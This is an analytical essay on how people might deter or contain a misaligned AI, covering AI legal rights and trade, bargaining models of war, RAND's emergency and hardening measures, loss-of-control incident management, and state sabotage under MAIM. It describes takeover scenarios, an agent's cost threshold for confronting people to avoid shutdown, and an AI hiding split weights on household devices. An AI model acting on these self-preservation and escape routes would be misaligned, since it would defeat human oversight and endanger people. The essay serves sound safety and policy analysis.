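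Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue over harm. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Today the buyer could take the vaccine and refuse to provide the computing time, and the system's owner could seize anything the system earned. With these rights, the system could enforce the sale in court. A contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other would be useless, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it.

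In the model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side. An attack can happen only once, while trade can continue, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking, and its gains grow with every further exchange.

The calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say impatience would in general just increase the number of exchanges required, but it could make any number insufficient. If each exchange is worth a fraction δ of the one before, the total can never exceed 3/(1 − δ), however long trade lasts. The total can exceed 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, an AI that valued next year at less than about 80 per cent of this year would still attack. A thousand exchanges a day would solve the problem, so the argument works only if trade is on a large scale.

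The model also fixes the value of victory at 5,000 while the gains from trade grow without limit. A victorious AI could keep building and inventing with everything it had captured, so it would have to weigh how much it could grow with people's help against how much it could grow without it.

Trade does not remove the danger that each side will attack out of fear of the other, because an AI that expects people to attack still does better by attacking first. If trade would eventually bring each side a payoff of 10,000, a side does better by trading when it thinks the other is more than about 17 per cent likely to trade too. If the payoff would be only 5,100, that threshold rises to about 91 per cent.

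Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict between the two groups. In a randomized trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism believable, but both sides were human, and neither could copy itself or outgrow the other within a few years.

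### Whether people would have anything to sell

Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI that does every job better than people could still gain from trading with them, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. Doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires the slower accountant.

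An AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might hire people for the same reason. If it were short of computer chips, it could pay people to maintain its servers and keep its chips for mathematics instead of using some to control repair robots. People can live without AI chips but not without energy, so if energy were the scarce resource, the AI would do better to take the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark".

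Comparative advantage is a good reason to think some trade would remain worthwhile, but it does not guarantee that people would earn enough to live on. It also shows only that trading with people is better for the AI than ignoring them, and taking what they own might be better still.

### Goldstein's bargaining model of war

*Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025) starts from the fact that most conflicts never become wars. War destroys part of what both sides want, so some peaceful division of it should leave both better off than fighting. If one side has a chance p of winning and war destroys a share d, that side expects p(1 − d) from war and its opponent expects (1 − p)(1 − d). With even chances and a fifth of everything destroyed, each expects 40 per cent of the original total. Both should prefer any deal that gives each more than that.

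A deal can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and that humans and the AI each think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each then expects 56 per cent from war, and no deal can give both of them that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to who would win a war, there would be no earlier war to learn from, and both sides would have reasons to bluff. People may also refuse to believe that an AI could beat them. If they are certain of victory, they will demand at least 80 per cent, and an AI that puts its own chances above 25 per cent will fight.

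Two sides that agree about the odds may still be unable to trust each other's promises, particularly if one is growing stronger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that humans have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only 30 per cent next year, and that 100 units are at stake each year. If they fight now, they expect 64 units a year, or 128 in total. If they make peace, the AI can offer them all 100 units this year, but next year it can push them down to 24, the amount they would then expect from war. That total of 124 is less than 128, so humans would attack now even though the AI had offered them everything it could.

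An AI can foresee that humans may attack it to stop it from becoming more powerful, and it may attack first. Goldstein's historical parallels include Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from becoming more powerful. He notes that sudden shifts in power are the most dangerous, because rivals can renegotiate during gradual ones. AI abilities sometimes jump without warning, and AI systems can help improve their successors.

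Compromise is difficult when a bargain would shift power between people and an AI, because even a small concession changes what each side can demand next. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and people who let an AI improve itself would soon face a stronger opponent.

Goldstein expects that humans and AI would struggle to limit a war once it began. Human enemies often stop at a coastline or spare cities because each side has cities to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may stand in the middle of human ones. He suggests creating artificial symmetries, for example by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city to a group of computers. Such a shared limit might help, but only if the AI cared about those computers and could not move its work elsewhere.

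Goldstein's most direct remedy for shifts in power is to cap the growth of AI abilities. Competing companies and governments would have to agree to the cap.

### When an agent prefers confrontation

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, the January 2026 model in which far-sighted misaligned agents tend to choose conflict, also gives the highest cost an agent would pay to escape the risk of shutdown:

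C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

Here γ is how much the agent values each period compared with the one before, and p is the chance that people shut it down in any period. The agent confronts people if the cost of doing so is below C*, which is measured in periods of normal reward. The second and third rows of the table apply the formula to lower shutdown risks than those in the paper's examples.

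| Value of next period (γ) | Risk of shutdown per period (p) | Highest cost it would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 49 periods' reward |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8 periods' reward |
| 0.99 | 0 | It never confronts |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.7 periods' reward |
| 0.5 | 50% | It never confronts |

Cutting the risk of shutdown from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent therefore makes a far-sighted agent much less willing to fight. Trade could have a similar effect. If trade roughly doubled its reward for as long as it cooperated, the agent in the first row would prefer peace even if confrontation itself did it no harm.

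In the model, a takeover always succeeds, which makes conflict look more attractive than it would be to an agent that could lose. If failure left it with nothing, the agent in the first row would fight only if its chance of success were at least 51 per cent, even if fighting caused no losses.

The paper's analysis then includes people's responses. If people know that an agent would lose nothing by fighting, they have a strong reason to shut it down before it can fight, and the agent has a reason to anticipate this. Peace is stable only if the agent would be worse off if it confronted them, whether because its values forbid confrontation or because the consequences for it would be bad enough.

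### An AI too strong to need a bargain

The bargain fails if the AI becomes so strong that it can defeat people with little loss to itself and has no use for their work. Salib and Goldstein accept this, writing that if the first candidates for rights are already that powerful, "We are dead either way." They also concede that rights could make matters worse, because a system might trade peacefully, use its earnings to become much stronger, and attack when people no longer had a chance of winning.

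Their main reply is that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to reach that point. It would need weapons that killed people without damaging anything it wanted, and it would need to win before people could destroy those things. They also argue that greater ability can increase the gains from trade, because the AI's time and chips become more valuable.

Giving AI systems rights would also give courts something to take away, so lawmakers could attach duties to those rights. A system might have to record how it used its computing power, and the law could forbid it from buying weapons or improving its own abilities without human oversight. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much a violation brought the system closer to ungovernable power, even if nobody had been harmed yet. These duties would work on a system that wanted to keep its property and expected courts to survive,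 but would do little to restrain one that had secretly prepared to overthrow the courts.

Finally, people could ensure that AI would lose a great deal in a conflict. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead-hand system" that would cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips after an AI attack. They expect the loss to harm AI far more than people, because most ordinary computing uses other hardware. They may underestimate the harm to people if hospitals, companies and governments depend on AI by then. Like Perimeter, the system would deter only an opponent that knew about it, and a false alarm could set it off. An AI could also stockpile chips or disable the system before attacking.

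Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights before AI systems are strong enough to threaten humanity. People would then be giving up profits they could have kept, which would be a more convincing sign of good faith than a promise made under pressure. They respond to the worry that the decision would be irreversible by arguing that people would probably unite to revoke the rights after a frightening attack. But the easier the rights are to revoke, the less an AI can rely on them. An innocent system might lose its property because a different one had attacked.

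### Making an attack fail

Deterrence by denial only requires people to make an agent's plan unlikely to work. They do not need to know what the agent values or to find it afterwards. In the earlier example of a government that wanted an island, success was worth 50 and peace 10. With no threat of retaliation, the government would choose peace only if its chance of success were below 20 per cent.

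An agent that gains nothing from peace might try even a plan with a tiny chance of success. Gruetzemacher (2026) likewise warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that systems may take large risks if they know their developers will soon replace them. But good defences can still stop an attack they failed to deter, unlike a threat of punishment, which is useless once the opponent has ignored it and won.

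RAND has studied what governments could do if such defences had already failed. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He examines three emergency measures that a government could in principle carry out alone and at short notice:

- exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics
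- shutting down the global internet
- releasing specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system

The proposed measures for stopping a rogue AI have a mixed chance of success and could do significant collateral damage, according to Vox. Vermeer told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". A rogue system would probably copy itself to every server it could reach, so shutting it down might mean shutting down much of the internet. An electromagnetic pulse would damage the computers that run hospitals and water supplies as well as the ones running the AI.

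Gruetzemacher reports that Vermeer considers a complete global network shutdown particularly difficult. Vermeer's proposed tools include a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down and delete the rogue system, and "digital vermin", simple programs that would multiply and compete with it for computing power. Vermeer is unsure the vermin could compete well enough. Gruetzemacher points out that a hunter would probably need as much freedom as the system it was hunting. People would then have two powerful agents at large and would have to trust one of them.

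These options are therefore weak substitutes for deterrence. They might be worth trying if the alternative were extinction, but a government would be reluctant to use them on suspicion alone. An AI that understood this could try to keep the evidence ambiguous.

### Managing a loss of control

Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which people could regain control by making extreme sacrifices from those in which they could not regain it at all. Where recovery is possible, the response depends on whether an AI is resisting or control has failed by accident, for example because many systems are reacting to one another too fast for people to follow. Accidents should trigger automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market falls. If an AI is resisting, officials would take increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

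| Severity | An AI that resists | An accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Watch it closely and isolate particular systems | Use automatic kill switches and human checkpoints |
| Class 1 | Cut networks and deny it computing power | Order emergency shutdowns by sector or country |
| Class 2 | Shut down electricity and production | Coordinate shutdowns across several countries |

The most severe measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shutting down the power would kill 10 million people and have a 50 per cent chance of stopping an AI that would otherwise kill a billion. The shutdown would save lives on average only if the alarm had more than a 2 per cent chance of being genuine. If real attacks are rare, many alarms may not meet even this low threshold. Officials would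 face something like a leader's choice whether to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, including the pressure to act before the chance is lost.

Stopping the AI's activities would not necessarily get rid of it. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an AI splits its weights, the numbers that define a trained model, into pieces and hides them on household devices. A small program monitors the news and reassembles the AI when people begin to restore their networks. The surest remedy would be to leave the networks off or replace the equipment, and either would be enormously expensive.

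Defences built in advance look more promising. Autonomous machines could require cryptographic authorization built into their hardware, and power stations could have physical switches that only people can operate. Vermeer and Heitzenrater at RAND, whose work Gruetzemacher draws on, propose closing off reliable methods of attack so that even a superintelligent agent has to try methods that may fail or expose it, such as persuading people to help. Officials could also practise responding to an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

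*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an online essay on RAND's proposals for protecting infrastructure, points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence would also stop people from misusing one. A rogue state or an ambitious company would face the same barriers, which is an advantage over methods that only correct an AI's goals. However, an adaptive adversary might need only one overlooked weakness to defeat such defences.

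Gruetzemacher expects strong defences to also deter an AI from attempting a takeover, because it would be less certain of success. Food reserves and backup power would also make officials more willing to order a shutdown, which would make the threat of a shutdown more believable. No AI has yet faced such defences in a real takeover attempt, so the size of this effect is unknown. The defences also conflict with the bargaining approach. An emergency switch meant for rogue systems could shut down peaceful ones too, and an AI that expected people to use it early would have more reason to attack first.

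### Threatening the developers instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed directing threats at states. Hendrycks leads the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI. They argue that any great power would act if a rival were building an AI that would give that rival lasting dominance. Other states would be in just as much danger if the rival lost control of the AI, so either prospect gives them a reason to sabotage the project.

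*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a stand-off in which states deter each other from racing ahead on AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. A state might start by spying on a rival's project, then secretly corrupt its software or have an insider tamper with its equipment. If that failed, the state could attack the power supply or cooling of the project's data centres, and finally bomb them. A government that expected this would gain little by racing ahead, and might accept limits as long as its rivals did too.

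Nuclear reasoning partly applies again because the opponent is a human government. It has territory and citizens to protect, it can understand a threat, and it can keep its existing AI industry if it holds back. But most of the proposed sabotage works by denial, since it aims to make the project fail. It also comes before the rival has done any harm. The bombing of the Iraqi reactor is therefore a closer precedent than nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack.

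Sabotage depends on knowing what a rival is doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a state watching chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or mistake ordinary progress for a bid for dominance and attack unnecessarily. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the largest projects would be hard to hide, because they need huge data centres and many employees, and AI companies are poorly protected against spies. They also suggest inspections in which AI tools would check a project without revealing its secrets. Their answer is convincing for a project that depends on enormous new data centres, but less so for a decisive improvement that a small team makes with computers it already has.

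The threat also needs a threshold. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which is unmistakable, AI improves gradually, so a government could always claim that its next model was only slightly better than the last. Hendrycks and his co-authors are most concerned about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve their successors. This narrows the problem, but a laboratory might automate most of its research over several years, and rivals would still have to decide how much automation was too much.

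The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be an act of war, and the victim might suspect that a larger attack was coming. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to explain their intended steps in advance, prefer cyberattacks to bombs, and build data centres far from cities. These measures would reduce deaths and misunderstandings, but they could also make sabotage seem safe enough to use often.

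In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that the race itself creates the temptation to sabotage, with or without their proposal. If so, discussing thresholds and responses beforehand is safer than improvising them in a crisis. That is a strong argument for talks between governments, but it gives less support to the claim that the threats would work, since states may be tempted to do things that fail.

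Sabotage may also have to succeed repeatedly. If each successful operation delays a project by a year, and a state has a 90 per cent chance of detecting and stopping the project each time, its chance of holding the project back for five years is only 59 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the need for repeated attacks distinguishes sabotage from nuclear deterrence, in which a state usually does not have to attack anything as long as its threat works.

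*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The country would then not need to identify a threshold and attack before a rival crosses it. But a country that has prepared only for hostile states could still be vulnerable to an AI that escapes from one of its own companies.

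### Capability and timing

The three approaches depend on different assumptions about how strong AI will be and how much warning people will have.

| Approach | What AI must be like | When people must act |
|---|---|---|
| Bargains | Strong enough to trade, but still in need of people and able to lose a war | Before it can win |
| Defences | Still dependent on equipment that people can protect or switch off | Before an attack, or soon after an escape |
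| Threats against developers | Not yet strong enough to protect its developers from sabotage | Before a rival completes it |

Bargains are the most sensitive to a sudden jump in AI's ability. Salib and Goldstein's proposal requires a long period in which AI is neither easy to control nor overwhelmingly strong, because trade has to accumulate enough value to be worth protecting. If that period lasted only a few months, the two sides would have little time to learn to trust each other. Defences can help even if the period is short, provided people have built them beforehand, but each improvement in AI may reveal weaknesses nobody had considered.

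Threats between states apply earliest, while human governments still decide whether to proceed, so they can draw most on experience with nuclear deterrence. They could provide time to build defences or change the law, but they could also lead to a conflict between nuclear powers that uses up that time. They do not restrain an AI that is already running outside anyone's control.

Combining the approaches would be sensible, but they can interfere with one another. A state that fears sabotage may hide its research, which makes it harder for others to judge how capable its AI is and so to bargain with that AI. It may also spread its computers across many secret sites to protect them from attack, which would make a rogue AI harder to switch off.
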